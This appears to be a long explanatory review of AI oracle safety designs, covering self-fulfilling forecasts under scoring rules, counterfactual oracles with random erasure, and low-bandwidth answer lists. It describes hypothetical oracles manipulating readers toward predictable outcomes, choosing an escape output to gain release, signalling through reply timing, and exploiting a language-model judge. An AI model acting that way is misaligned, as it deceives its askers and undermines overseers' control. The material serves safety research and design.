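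The lie shrinks quickly as the influence weakens. If the slope is 0.25 and the self-consistent forecast is still 40%, the report that scores best under the quadratic rule is 35%, which makes the event's probability 38.75%. With a slope of 0.1, the report is off by about one percentage point.

### Looking for a scoring rule that restores honesty

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always makes the self-consistent forecast the best one. For every such rule, they can construct a reaction function with a single self-consistent forecast and a slope below 1 for which some other report scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best report for a randomly drawn smooth reaction function is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at the edge of the range.

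The worked example shows why. If the oracle reports 0.39 instead of 0.40, the squared error rises from zero to only 0.000025, while the remaining uncertainty falls by about 0.001, roughly forty times as much. Starting from an honest report, a small lie barely reduces accuracy because the error is squared, but the benefit of influencing the event grows in proportion to the lie.

The paper also gives an upper bound on the forecast's error. For two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the gap between the forecast and the event's actual probability is at most the steepest slope of g times the forecast's distance from 50%. With a slope of 0.5, the error can't exceed 25 percentage points, and with a slope of 0.01, half a point. An asker who knows that readers hardly respond to the forecast can therefore accept an ordinary scoring rule.

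For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the asker likes, if they know an upper limit on the slope of g. Like the quadratic score, this rule has the form G(p) + (x − p)G′(p), where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Unless the best report is 0 or 1, the size of its error is the slope of g times G′(p)/G″(p). Choosing G(p) = e^(50p) makes that ratio 1/50 for every p. In the worked example, the best report becomes 42%, and the event then has a probability of 41%.

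The same rule penalizes a given small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model trained with this rule might learn to forecast well near two-thirds and badly near one-half, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary this much, and that the variation grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

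With three or more outcomes, even this imperfect solution no longer works. Suppose the question is whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. A yes-or-no forecast can only move up or down, but a forecast over three outcomes can also move sideways, along a line of forecasts that would all get the same expected score if they were true. For any proper scoring rule, the researchers construct readers who react to a sideways misreport by making the outcome easier to predict, which raises the oracle's expected score. The error they prove unavoidable is small, about 0.013 times the strength of the readers' reaction when that reaction is weak. So the theorem rules out arbitrary precision but doesn't rule out rules that work fairly well.

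In simulations, ordinary scoring rules do considerably worse than that minimum. Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear reaction functions for questions with five outcomes and calculated the best report under the quadratic score in 948 cases. The distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. These results show that large errors can occur without a carefully chosen example. However, the simulated readers are toy models whose influence varies at random, so the results are little guide to how wrong a published economic forecast would be.

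Another way to restore honesty is to audit the forecaster and fine any misreport that is caught. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) makes the audit more likely to catch a misreport the further it lies from the true probability. In the drift model, announcing a forecast pulls the event's probability part of the way towards it. With a pull of one half and an initial probability of 0.4, the reaction function is the same as in the worked example, except that 0.4 is now also the probability when nobody reads a forecast. If the expected fine is (k/2)(p − 0.4)², the best report under the quadratic rule is 0.4 − 0.1/k, which is 0.3 for k = 1 and 0.39 for k = 10. The fine makes the misreport smaller but never removes it, and Chan proves that the same holds for every strictly proper rule unless the initial probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

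Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary instead of rewarding accuracy. The report can then affect the forecaster's income only through the expected fine, which honesty minimises. For a human expert, this resembles ordinary employment. But the auditor needs some independent idea of the true probability, which makes the need for a forecaster less clear, and Chan admits that it is unclear how to fine an AI system.

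The kind of honesty this remedy enforces can also produce incorrect forecasts. In Chan's other model, reversion, a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. If the candidate's initial chance is 90%, announcing 90% lowers it to about 64%. The self-consistent forecast would be about 78%. A salaried forecaster would still say 90%, because the audit compares the report with the initial probability.

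### Worlds that are easy to predict

The oracle in the worked example lowers its loss by pushing the event's probability towards zero. More generally, an oracle that chooses its forecasts for their expected score has an incentive to favour predictable worlds, whatever happens in them. At a self-consistent forecast p, the expected quadratic loss is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

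In the bank-run example, this has unpleasant results. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, so the scoring rule is indifferent between a bank that probably survives and one that probably fails. And if the oracle may also misreport, its best answer under the quadratic rule is that a run is certain:

| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run after the announcement | Expected loss |
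|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The oracle predicts a run because, in this example, a near-certain run is easier to forecast than whatever would follow a reassuring announcement, not because it is trying to ruin the bank. A forecast of a 10% chance of failure would also have been accurate, and the bank would probably have survived.

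Making the oracle honest doesn't remove this preference. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between others never scores best among them. The exponential rule above keeps the error very small, but it favours the highest self-consistent forecast, here a 90% chance of a run. Its mirror image, built from e^(−50p), favours the lowest. An asker who knows a run would be bad can choose the second rule, but this means deciding in advance which outcome the oracle should bring about.

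Heitzig objects to letting the oracle choose among self-fulfilling predictions. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove correct if the oracle announced it. Whichever number it picks, the oracle decides something about her company on grounds she didn't give in her question. Heitzig wants the oracle to use a fixed rule to report a set of values instead.

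Questions about quantities create the same incentive. Suppose a shop owner asks for next year's profit. If she stays open, the profit will average $50,000 with a standard deviation of $40,000, so even the best honest forecast has an expected quadratic loss of 1.6 billion squared dollars. If the oracle answers "zero", she may close the shop, which would make the profit zero. A forecast of zero has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of her closing is above 61%. If she does close, she will probably never find out that the shop was healthy, because the forecast came true.

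A perfectly accurate forecast can be far from the probability the event would have had without a forecast. If readers always make an event a tenth of a percentage point less likely than the forecast they read, until it can't become any less likely, the only self-consistent forecast is 0, and if they make it slightly more likely instead, the only one is 100%. This holds whether the event would have had a probability of 20% or 70% without a forecast. For a reaction function g(p) = a + bp with a slope b below 1, the self-consistent forecast is a/(1 − b), so with a slope of 0.99, any small change in a changes the forecast by 100 times as much.

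Few readers follow a forecast closely enough to make it come true. A large firm's sales depend far more on its products and customers than on anyone's forecast. Strong reactions are more plausible when people mainly care what others will do, as in a bank run, or when the forecast suggests a new course of action. For example, a business owner who hears that her profit will be twenty times the usual figure may conclude that one of her riskier projects is about to succeed and put all her money into it.

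An oracle can deliberately exploit its readers only if it works out what would follow from each possible answer and compares the results. A system that extrapolates from past data may never do this, although it could learn which kinds of forecast tend to come true if its data come from a world that has already reacted to its forecasts. Whether training produces an oracle that searches for such forecasts is a separate question from whether the scoring rule would reward it for doing so.

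Oesterheld and colleagues describe training methods that would avoid the reward. The basic idea is to hold the event's probability fixed at its value after the last forecast, choose the best forecast for that value, and repeat. In the worked example, this moves the forecast from 0.3 to 0.35, 0.375 and eventually 0.4. In the bank-run example, a first forecast of 55% would drift down to 10%, and one of 65% would drift up to 90%. The final forecast is accurate, and nobody has optimised the choice among self-consistent forecasts, but the probability of a bank run still depends on where the procedure happens to start.

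### Accurate forecasts that do harm

In medicine, a forecast can harm people even without an oracle that favours predictable worlds. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem. Boeken and colleagues, who cite this work, make the more general point that a forecast can be correct even when the outcome is undesirable.

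A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hospital gives a demanding treatment to everyone with a certain disease, and 40% of the frail patients survive. Without the treatment, only 20% would. The hospital introduces a model that predicts survival, and doctors decide to spare patients the treatment if their predicted chance is below 50%. The model predicts 40% for frail patients, so they go untreated, and their survival rate falls to 20%. When the hospital updates the model on the new records, it predicts 20% for these patients. That prediction is now correct, and it will stay correct as long as doctors follow their rule.

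In this case, 20% is the only self-consistent forecast. A forecast below 50% leads to no treatment and 20% survival, while a higher one leads to treatment and 40% survival, which is below the forecast. A scoring rule that guaranteed honesty would therefore not help the patients. Checking the model's accuracy after its introduction wouldn't reveal the problem and might even make the model look successful. The doctors' mistake was to withhold the treatment because of a forecast about patients who had all received it. They needed conditional forecasts of a patient's chance of survival, one with the treatment and one without it.

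Credit scores can work in a similar way. A low score makes borrowing more expensive, and the extra cost makes default more likely. A default then seems to confirm the score.

Forecasts meant for a whole society raise the same concern. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a public platform for predictions about the consequences of advanced AI and considers what would happen if people trusted it. A gloomy forecast could cause panic, a scramble for resources or resignation, and so help bring about the future it describes. If governments adopted forecasts as targets, people could change their behaviour and make the forecasts false, and repeated failures would quickly erode public trust. The proposal recommends showing several scenarios side by side and saying what will happen "if no action is taken", instead of presenting one future as settled. These precautions are sensible, but *Save 2050* is a plan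 and offers no evidence of how readers respond to either kind of wording.

### Questions whose answers readers cannot change

If g is flat, the problem disappears. The safest questions in this respect concern things that no reader can influence, such as facts about the past, mathematical truths and events like eclipses. For these, the ordinary theory of proper scoring rules applies in full. (An answer can still be dangerous to know.)

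However, the result that determines the score must be one that readers can't influence, and it may differ from the fact in the question. For example, whether a suspect committed a burglary last year is a fact about the past. But if the machine scores the answer by a jury's verdict, the oracle is predicting the outcome of a future trial, and jurors may read its answer. The asker can avoid this by scoring the answer against something already fixed, such as a sealed DNA result.

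Questions about mathematics can also lead to self-fulfilling predictions. A forecast cannot affect whether a conjecture is true, but it can affect whether somebody proves it. If the oracle confidently answers "yes" to "Will somebody prove this conjecture within five years?", more mathematicians may try. The same problem arises if the asker words the question as "Is this conjecture true?" but counts only a proof found within five years as a "yes". Asking the oracle for a proof and having a computer check it avoids the problem, because people's reactions do not affect whether the proof is valid.

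A similar distinction applies between natural events and their consequences. Readers can't prevent an earthquake, so a forecast of its magnitude won't affect the magnitude, but a credible forecast of the number of deaths would change that number by prompting people to leave buildings. Readers can't change tomorrow's rainfall either, but the average temperature in 2080 depends partly on what people do about emissions before then.

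An event that people could change given time can still be nearly immune to a forecast made shortly before it. Boeken and colleagues mention researchers who forecast Covid cases only a short time ahead, so that new public health measures would hardly affect the numbers. This works better for infections than for recorded cases, because people could respond to an alarming forecast by getting tested the next day. Forecasting only a short time ahead also rules out the long-range forecasts that policymakers need most.

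Showing a prediction to fewer people also weakens its effect on the outcome, but a single reader can be enough to change what happens. If a fund that owns a tenth of a company's shares asks whether their price will rise this month, the trades it makes after reading the answer may determine whether the price rises.

The asker should look at the steepest part of the reaction function, because the average slope can be misleading. Suppose a fund ignores the oracle, except that a program sells all the fund's shares whenever the forecast probability of a fall exceeds 70%. Most changes in the forecast would have no effect, so a survey of past forecasts might suggest that the question is safe. But moving the forecast from 69% to 71% could cause the fall, and an oracle that maximised its score would have a reason to do so.

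## Questions about a world in which nobody reads the answer

The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for forecasts that nobody reads, so readers' reactions don't affect its score even when readers can change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a design in which the asker switches the oracle off after every answer, before anyone reads the answer. That oracle would have no reason to manipulate its readers, but it would be useless because it would have no reason to tell the truth either. So they keep the early shutdown for most answers and add a rare random event, an erasure, in which a machine scores the answer and no person ever sees it.

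For a question about a company's share price in three months, the procedure has five steps:

1. The asker specifies which price to forecast, where the machine will look it up, and a proper scoring rule.
2. The oracle gives its forecast, and nobody looks at it yet.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the forecast. The chance might be one in a hundred.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, which ends the episode. Only then do people read the forecast.
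5. If there is an erasure, the machine keeps the forecast out of sight for three months, looks up the price and gives the oracle its score.

The asker reads about 99 forecasts out of 100, and the oracle gets no reward for those. It still has an incentive to forecast well every time, because it can't predict which forecast the machine will score. If it could detect that people were going to read a particular answer, every possible answer would get zero reward, so it would have no incentive to answer honestly.

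Three-month forecasts also become less burdensome, because an episode stays open that long only if the answer is erased. If it isn't erased, the asker can start another episode at once. The asker can also use a single erasure event for many questions and reward the oracle with the sum of its scores.

### Why the honest forecast earns most

Let I_E be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for an answer o to a question about a quantity F is then R = I_E · S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule. Cases without an erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward is

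E(R) = P(E) · E(S(F, o) | E).

The random device fixes P(E), which leaves the oracle only the other factor to improve. Under the quadratic score, that factor is

−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)².

Nobody reads the forecast o after an erasure, so o can't affect E(F | E) or Var(F | E). An oracle scored on what happens after people read its forecast could gain by reducing the variance, for example by scaring a company into bankruptcy, but this oracle can't. Its best answer is therefore o = E(F | E), the expected price given that nobody reads the forecast. Any other proper scoring rule gives the same result. Making erasures rarer shrinks every expected reward in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

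The escape output e, which eventually gets the oracle released in Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case, now earns nothing. If people read e, the episode has already ended with a reward of zero, so anything the oracle gains after its release comes too late to count. If an erasure happens, nobody reads e, so nobody releases the oracle. The machine scores e as a forecast, and the score is presumably very low.

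Some readers of *Oracle paper*, the post in which Armstrong announced this work, were not convinced. One imagined an oracle that answers every question with e because somebody is bound to read it eventually. Armstrong replied that an oracle with an episodic reward would not choose its answers to influence what happens after the episode. Whether training would produce such an oracle is a separate problem. Another reader worried about an oracle that treats its own choice as evidence about other oracles. That oracle could reason that if it chooses e, earlier oracles that reason the same way probably did too, and one of them may already be free and about to release it just before it is shut down. Choosing e would not cause any of this, but would make it seem more likely to the oracle. The derivation does not account for this kind of reasoning.

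The scoring rule needs extra care if the oracle also chooses what to forecast. Suppose the asker wants the most likely share price and its probability, and the oracle believes there is a 40% chance of $80, a 30% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of $160. For a price with probability p, an honest report has an expected quadratic score of −p(1 − p). That is −0.24 for $80 but 0 for a price of a million dollars, so the oracle would do best to name a million dollars and truthfully give it a probability of 0. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by requiring the function g in their general formula to be increasing. With g(o) = o², an honest report has an expected score of p², which is 0.16 for $80, 0.09 for $100 and 0 for a million dollars, so the oracle answers "$80, with a probability of 40%".

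### The same design as a causal diagram

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, represent the design with a diagram in which arrows stand for causal influence. For an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Arrows also run from the question, the answer and the state of the world to the reward, because all three together determine whether the answer was correct. The paper proves that a system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward. Here an arrow leads from the state of the world to the reward, and the system can influence that state through its answer.

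In the counterfactual oracle, a biased coin flip determines which arrows are removed from the causal diagram. If people are going to read the answer, the reward is zero whatever happens, so no arrows lead to the reward and the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. If a machine is going to score the answer, the arrow from the answer to the world is removed instead. The oracle would still gain from influencing the world, but it has no means of doing so. The design therefore relies on nobody reading the erased answers, because even one technician reading one would restore the arrow from the answer to the world.

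*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) combines the two cases in one diagram with two copies of the world. The answer influences the actual world, while the reward depends on a counterfactual world in which no one reads the answer. No chain of arrows leads from the actual world to the reward, so the system has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

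### Erasures that happen only in the oracle's planning

If the oracle can work out what would happen in a world where nobody reads its answer, the asker may not need to erase any real answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a system that learns a model of its surroundings, then deliberately changes the model before using it to plan. The system finds the action that would do best in the altered model and performs it in reality.

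An oracle acts by displaying text on a screen. It plans with a model in which people always see a blank screen. It looks for the text that would best predict what happens to the people in the model, then shows that text to real people. It has no incentive to manipulate anyone, since nobody in the model reads its answer.

The asker gets to read every answer, but the oracle must now predict how people behave after a blank screen without ever having seen it happen. Holtman points out that real erasures solve this problem, because they work like the exploratory actions some learning systems take to see what happens. As a substitute, he suggests using times when people asked about something else. To predict whether a bank will fail, the oracle could learn from weeks in which people asked only about the weather, since those answers told them nothing about the bank.

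This substitute would make banks look safer than they are. People are more likely to ask about a bank when they are already worried about it, so the weeks without such questions tend to be the calmer ones. Random erasure avoids this bias because a coin flip decides which answers are erased, whether or not people are worried.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If a company's forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erasures, the cases in which nobody saw its forecasts.

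For a company with an undisturbed profit of 6, a fully trained network predicts 6. Publishing that forecast then raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast solves p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5.

| Profit if nobody reads the forecast | Oracle's forecast | Profit after publication | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
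| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

The researchers plotted the average squared error during training for erased and published forecasts. It fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones, because the network was predicting profits in a world where nobody had seen its forecast. Once the network has learned these undisturbed profits perfectly, each published forecast is too low by 30% of the undisturbed profit. The squared error averaged over the 26 companies is then about 19, and further training can't reduce it.

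The experiment illustrates what the oracle's answers mean, but it provides little evidence about safety. A network this small does not model investors, so it could not have manipulated them under any scoring rule. The plot's horizontal axis counts only erased episodes, so it understates the number of questions needed. If one answer in a hundred is erased, training on 500 erased episodes takes about 50,000 questions.

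### Which questions the asker can put

The machine can score an answer only if something happens after an erasure that settles the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example "Will this medical treatment work?" The answer is informative only if doctors would still test the treatment after an erasure and the machine would receive the result. If they would instead drop the idea and the machine would record "no evidence of benefit", the oracle would predict that record even for an excellent treatment.

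So the asker has to commit to a trial that will probably never take place. If the trial costs $10 million and one answer in a hundred is erased, the average cost per question is $100,000. But when an erasure happens, the asker has to pay the full $10 million without having learned anything from the oracle, and will be tempted to back out. If the oracle predicts this, its forecast will reflect it. One commenter on *Contest* suggested insuring against erasures, which should be affordable because they are rare.

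Armstrong applied the same idea to choosing which research to fund. Suppose a donor has a million proposals for AI safety research. The donor promises that, if an erasure happens, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. The oracle predicts which team would most consistently outperform the others. The people who judge the two teams' work have never seen the oracle's answer, so it can't have swayed them.

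The random draw will almost never include the team the oracle named. If the machine can score the answer only when that team is drawn, about two erasures in a million will produce a score. An ideal maximiser would still give the best answer, since a small probability doesn't change the ranking of answers, but a system that has to learn from its scores would learn almost nothing. A shortlist of ten teams would make the scheme far more workable.

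Another contest entry avoids the need to arrange tests by giving the oracle all the open questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that are due to be settled before a certain date. The oracle returns a forecast for each question, and after an erasure its score is the number of Metaculus points those forecasts would have earned. The site's users have already worded the questions so that they can be settled, and this will happen whether or not the oracle exists. The remaining risk is that the official result differs from what the asker cares about. A contestant who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. They signed one that collapsed two days later, so forecasters who had rightly expected no lasting peace got the question wrong.

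The same contestant's entry also shows that a small change can undo the design. In it, people would settle the questions after an erasure, look at the oracle's forecasts and then calculate its reward. If someone reads the answer before the oracle gets its reward, an escape output can work again, so the machine must calculate the score and end the episode without showing the answer to anyone.

The machine must also be impossible to manipulate. This is plausible if it only looks up the price in a source that the oracle can't alter and subtracts one number from another. It is less plausible if a language model has to judge whether two essays are similar, because some texts might exploit flaws in the judge. The design helps because a simple machine is harder to manipulate than a person, so the advantage shrinks as the machine gets more complicated.

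### Why the asker must not try again after an erasure

When an answer is erased, the asker will naturally want to put the question to another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle might foresee it, and would then forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

The event with the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5p, which has a probability of 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast, shows how much damage this does. A lone counterfactual oracle answers 0.3. If the asker will consult one replacement after an erasure, and each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, the replacement answers 0.3. People read that answer 99% of the time, and when they do, the event's probability is 0.35. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 0.35 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3495. With more replacements, the first answer gets closer to 0.4, the self-consistent forecast, so an asker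 who keeps trying until an answer gets through has in effect abandoned the counterfactual design.

A commenter on *Oracle paper* proposed that the oracle instead assume that all later answers will be erased too. Armstrong replied that the answers would then describe an extremely unlikely world, in which the asker would probably be very frustrated. With a 1% chance of erasure, three erasures in a row happen once in a million attempts. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid repeated questions. His sample entry for the contest, which asks for Google's share price in a month, includes a promise not to ask any oracle the question during that month if the answer is erased.

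### Disasters that would destroy the scoring machine

The counterfactual oracle can't warn of a disaster that would prevent the machine from scoring its answer. Wei Dai pointed this out about two of the questions he entered in the contest. In one, the oracle would predict future newspaper articles, partly so that people could learn of disasters in advance, and in the other it would predict crimes. He warned that the forecasts might give a false sense of security.

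Suppose there is a 20% chance of a flood, and half of all floods would destroy the machine. The oracle's answer affects its reward only if the machine survives. The machine has a 90% chance of surviving, which includes a 10% chance that a flood happens and leaves it intact. The forecast that maximizes the oracle's expected reward is therefore 10/90, or about 11%. If every flood would destroy the machine, that forecast is zero. Putting the machine on high ground solves the problem for floods, but no location is safe from a global catastrophe.

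One commenter suggested giving the oracle a provisional score immediately, as if the disaster were certain to happen, and correcting the score later if the machine survives, so that a destroyed machine would count as a disaster. Wei Dai replied that this might work if designers could make an oracle care directly about its reward, but that a system that learns from its scores can't learn from cases in which the training equipment is gone.

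He did see some use in forecasts of failed attacks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody attacks the oracle, and nine in ten attacks would destroy the machine. The chance of a failed attack is then 1%, and the chance of no attack is 90%. The oracle's forecast covers only the cases in which the machine survives, so it puts the chance of an attack at 1/91, or about 1.1%. An asker who knows this can treat the small number as a sign of a much larger danger.

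### The objection that the answer describes the wrong world

Even a well-chosen question gets an answer about a world that the asker is no longer in. Heitzig argues that anyone who has read a forecast knows that its premise, "assuming nobody reads this", is false. He adds that the asker was never in the unread world, because they knew when they asked that they would read the answer. This goes slightly too far for a design that really erases some answers, since the asker might have ended up in that world. But it is true of every answer that somebody reads. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, reading the forecast can make it wrong.

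A possible reply draws on Holtman, who says that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want its predictions to become "self-negating prophecies". In Boeken and colleagues' Covid example, officials impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of a wave exceeds 50%. A counterfactual oracle forecasts that a wave is certain, because the officials would do nothing without a forecast. The officials read the forecast and impose distancing, which prevents the wave. The forecast turns out to be false, but it gave the officials the warning they needed.

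Suppose a factory has a 0.3 probability of closing if nobody reads the forecast, but reading "0.3" raises the probability to 0.35. The asker wants to insure the workers against the closure. An insurer who relies on the forecast will charge $300 for a policy that pays $1,000, although the expected payout is now $350. Heitzig's objection is right about this use of the forecast, and Holtman's reply doesn't help, because the forecast has made the closure more likely instead of preventing it.

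The forecast is more useful if the asker could keep the factory open with a loan. It gives a 30% chance of closure if nobody gets a warning, which is a sensible basis for deciding whether to step in. But it doesn't include the five percentage points that publishing it would add to the risk.

The error is also modest compared with what an ordinary scoring rule would produce in the same case:

| How the oracle arrives at its forecast | Forecast | Probability once people have read it | Error |
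|---|---|---|---|
| It earns a score only after an erasure | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| It earns a quadratic score for the outcome after people have read the forecast | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| It must give a self-consistent forecast | 40% | 40% | None |

Under some assumptions about how readers react to ranges, Heitzig's rule for reporting a set of values gives a range here from 30%, the probability if nobody reads the answer, to 40%, the self-consistent forecast.

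The reply about warnings holds only if readers use the forecast to add precautions. The forecast describes a world in which nobody reads it and people take all their usual precautions, so a reassuring forecast is not a reason to drop them. In the hospital example, a counterfactual oracle would forecast 40% survival for frail patients, because doctors who never saw a forecast would treat everyone. Doctors who withheld the treatment because 40% seemed too low would still halve their patients' chances.

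One entry in the contest narrows the gap between the two worlds by delaying the answer. Suppose a laboratory plans a year of research that might become dangerous. The oracle chooses a day, which a machine keeps secret until it sends the researchers an alert on that day. If the oracle's answer is erased, no alert comes, and at the end of the year the researchers enter the day on which they wish they had received one. The oracle's score is minus the squared difference between that day and the day it chose. Before the alert, the researchers can't tell whether the answer has been erased or the day hasn't come yet, so both worlds are the same up to that point. The scheme depends on the researchers recognising the danger in hindsight and still being able to report it.

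Heitzig's objection is also much weaker if an answer is useful in either world. A proof that mathematicians would have found without the oracle is just as valid once somebody reads it. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions for a counterfactual oracle were of this kind. They asked what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

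## Questions with a short list of permitted answers

People read every answer that a low-bandwidth oracle gives, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. Its answers therefore concern the world the asker is actually in, which avoids Heitzig's objection to the counterfactual oracle. But unlike that oracle, it can gain from how its readers react, so safety has to come from the list of permitted answers, which the asker writes and checks in advance.

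Suppose a foundation has 32 research projects to choose from. It checks that it would be willing to fund any of them, decides how it will score a project's results after a year, and asks the oracle for a number from 1 to 32. It funds the project with that number and enters the score a year later, which ends the episode. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst-case model, the oracle can no longer produce the escape output e, unless e is one of the 32 numbers.

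*Confirmed Selective Oracle*, a post about a nearly identical design, does not assume that the oracle means well. In its example, the oracle picks one of 1,000 shares, and a year later people type in the share's current rank. The oracle's only aim is to make that number small. The post calls this aim very unsafe, so it rules out letting the oracle ask clarifying questions and recommends observing the oracle as little as possible.

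The timing of an answer can also carry a message. If the oracle may reply at any second within an hour, it can send any of 3,600 messages by choosing when to reply, over a hundred times as many as it can send by choosing from the list of 32 projects. The asker can prevent this by having a machine release every answer at a fixed time.

### How much influence a short list leaves

A choice among k answers carries log₂ k bits, so a choice from the foundation's list of 32 carries five bits. To see why the list's length matters, suppose one in 100,000 entries that look acceptable to an asker would do serious harm.

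| Permitted answers | Bits | Chance that the list contains a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 32 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1% |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | Over 99.99% |

An oracle that gains from the harm will pick a harmful entry whenever the list contains one. Picking at random would do harm once in 100,000 times, however long the list was. Letting the oracle choose therefore multiplies the risk by up to k, the number of entries on the list.

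The figure of one in 100,000 is invented. The real figure is unknown and would depend on the subject, the reader and what the reader does next, so nobody knows the longest safe message. One entrant in *Contest* suggested asking the oracle how many bits it would need to do humanity significant harm if it were malevolent. The entrant argued that if the oracle lied about this, people would probably not want to read any of its answers. But they would have to notice the lie, and an oracle that wanted longer messages would have a reason to name a high number.

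*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment on message length. A chess player would receive advice from a much stronger program, whose goal might be for the player to win or to lose. The player would know the odds of each but not which kind of adviser they had. Researchers could vary what the adviser may send, from a single move to several moves with justifications, and see when the player does better by ignoring the advice. The paper reports no results, and Miller and colleagues call the oracle approach "only moderately promising".

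Chess also shows how much damage a short message can do. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a suggested move carries only about five bits of information. A hostile adviser can still make the player lose by suggesting moves that look good but fail a few turns later.

The paper contrasts this with a game in which a prize lies behind one of N doors. The player should take the adviser's choice if the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds 1/N, because a wrong door is no worse than an unlucky guess. With 32 doors, a chance of just over 3% is enough. The foundation is in a similar position if the worst any of its projects can do is waste a grant, but limiting the list to 32 offers little protection if one of them could cause an epidemic.

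### When naming an option changes its score

Let V₀(o) be the expected score of option o if nobody knows which option the oracle named, and let V(o) be its expected score if people know that the oracle named o. A question is independent of its answer if the two are equal for every option on the list L:

V(o) = V₀(o) for all o in L.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider a weaker condition, under which a question is top-answer-preserving. Knowing the answer may change the scores, but the best option has to stay the same. In symbols:

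argmax V(o) = argmax V₀(o), with both taken over the options in L.

Here "argmax" means the option with the highest value. The oracle maximises V, so if this condition holds, its answer also identifies the option with the highest V₀.

Suppose the foundation has narrowed its choice to projects A and B, and the score is the chance of success. Publicity about the oracle's choice brings that project more staff and donations. The table gives two versions of the example, which differ only in how much this publicity helps B.

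| Project | Nobody knows the oracle's choice | Named, publicity helps B a little | Named, publicity helps B a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

If publicity helps B only a little, the oracle names A, which was the better project anyway. If publicity helps B a lot, the oracle names B, which becomes the better project only because the oracle named it.

A starts 0.10 ahead of B, and naming adds 0.05 to A, so B overtakes A only if naming adds more than 0.15 to B. Naming adds 0.12 to B in one version and 0.40 in the other, so B overtakes A only in the second.

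If the foundation only wants a successful project, B can be a good answer, since a 90% chance of success is better than 65%. But the foundation would be mistaken to conclude that B is the better project on its merits and fund ten more like it without any publicity. And if B scores 0.90 only because the judges defer to the oracle, the foundation has gained nothing.

Naming an option can also lower its score. *Confirmed Selective Oracle* considers an oracle that could have found the best of the 1,000 shares if nobody had learned its answer. If people trade on the answer, the oracle may do no better than naming a share in the top ten. In the post, this loss is acceptable because the asker will act on the answer and wants advice that still holds afterwards.

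One of Armstrong's sample entries for the contest asks which of his friends will surprise him most in the next two weeks. Someone who reads a friend's name will watch that friend for surprises, so the answer is probably partly self-fulfilling. Armstrong noted that he had so few friends that the answer would carry only about three bits of information. He partly wanted to learn what "surprise" meant to him, and the oracle's answer could slightly influence that.

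### How an asker could tell whether the top answer would change

If a question is about something that readers can't influence, the oracle's answer can't affect the outcome. In one contest entry, the oracle predicts whether an earthquake of a certain size will strike a certain area within a certain time, and it can answer only "yes" or "no". An answer of "no" ends the episode with a reward of zero. After a "yes", the oracle gets 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happens and −1 if it doesn't. If the oracle thinks the probability is q, a "yes" has an expected reward of q/p − 1, which is positive only when q is greater than p. With p set at 0.2, the rewards are 4 and −1, and "yes" means the oracle puts the chance above 20%.

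In other cases, it helps if the asker can see how every option turned out. A small investor who asks which of 1,000 shares will rise most can check a year later how all of them did, including the 999 the investor didn't buy. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score that compares a recommendation with an external outcome, whether or not the asker follows it. It also notes that ordinary scoring fails if the asker always follows the advice and sees only the results of the chosen action. The foundation has this problem because it never learns what the 31 unfunded projects would have achieved.

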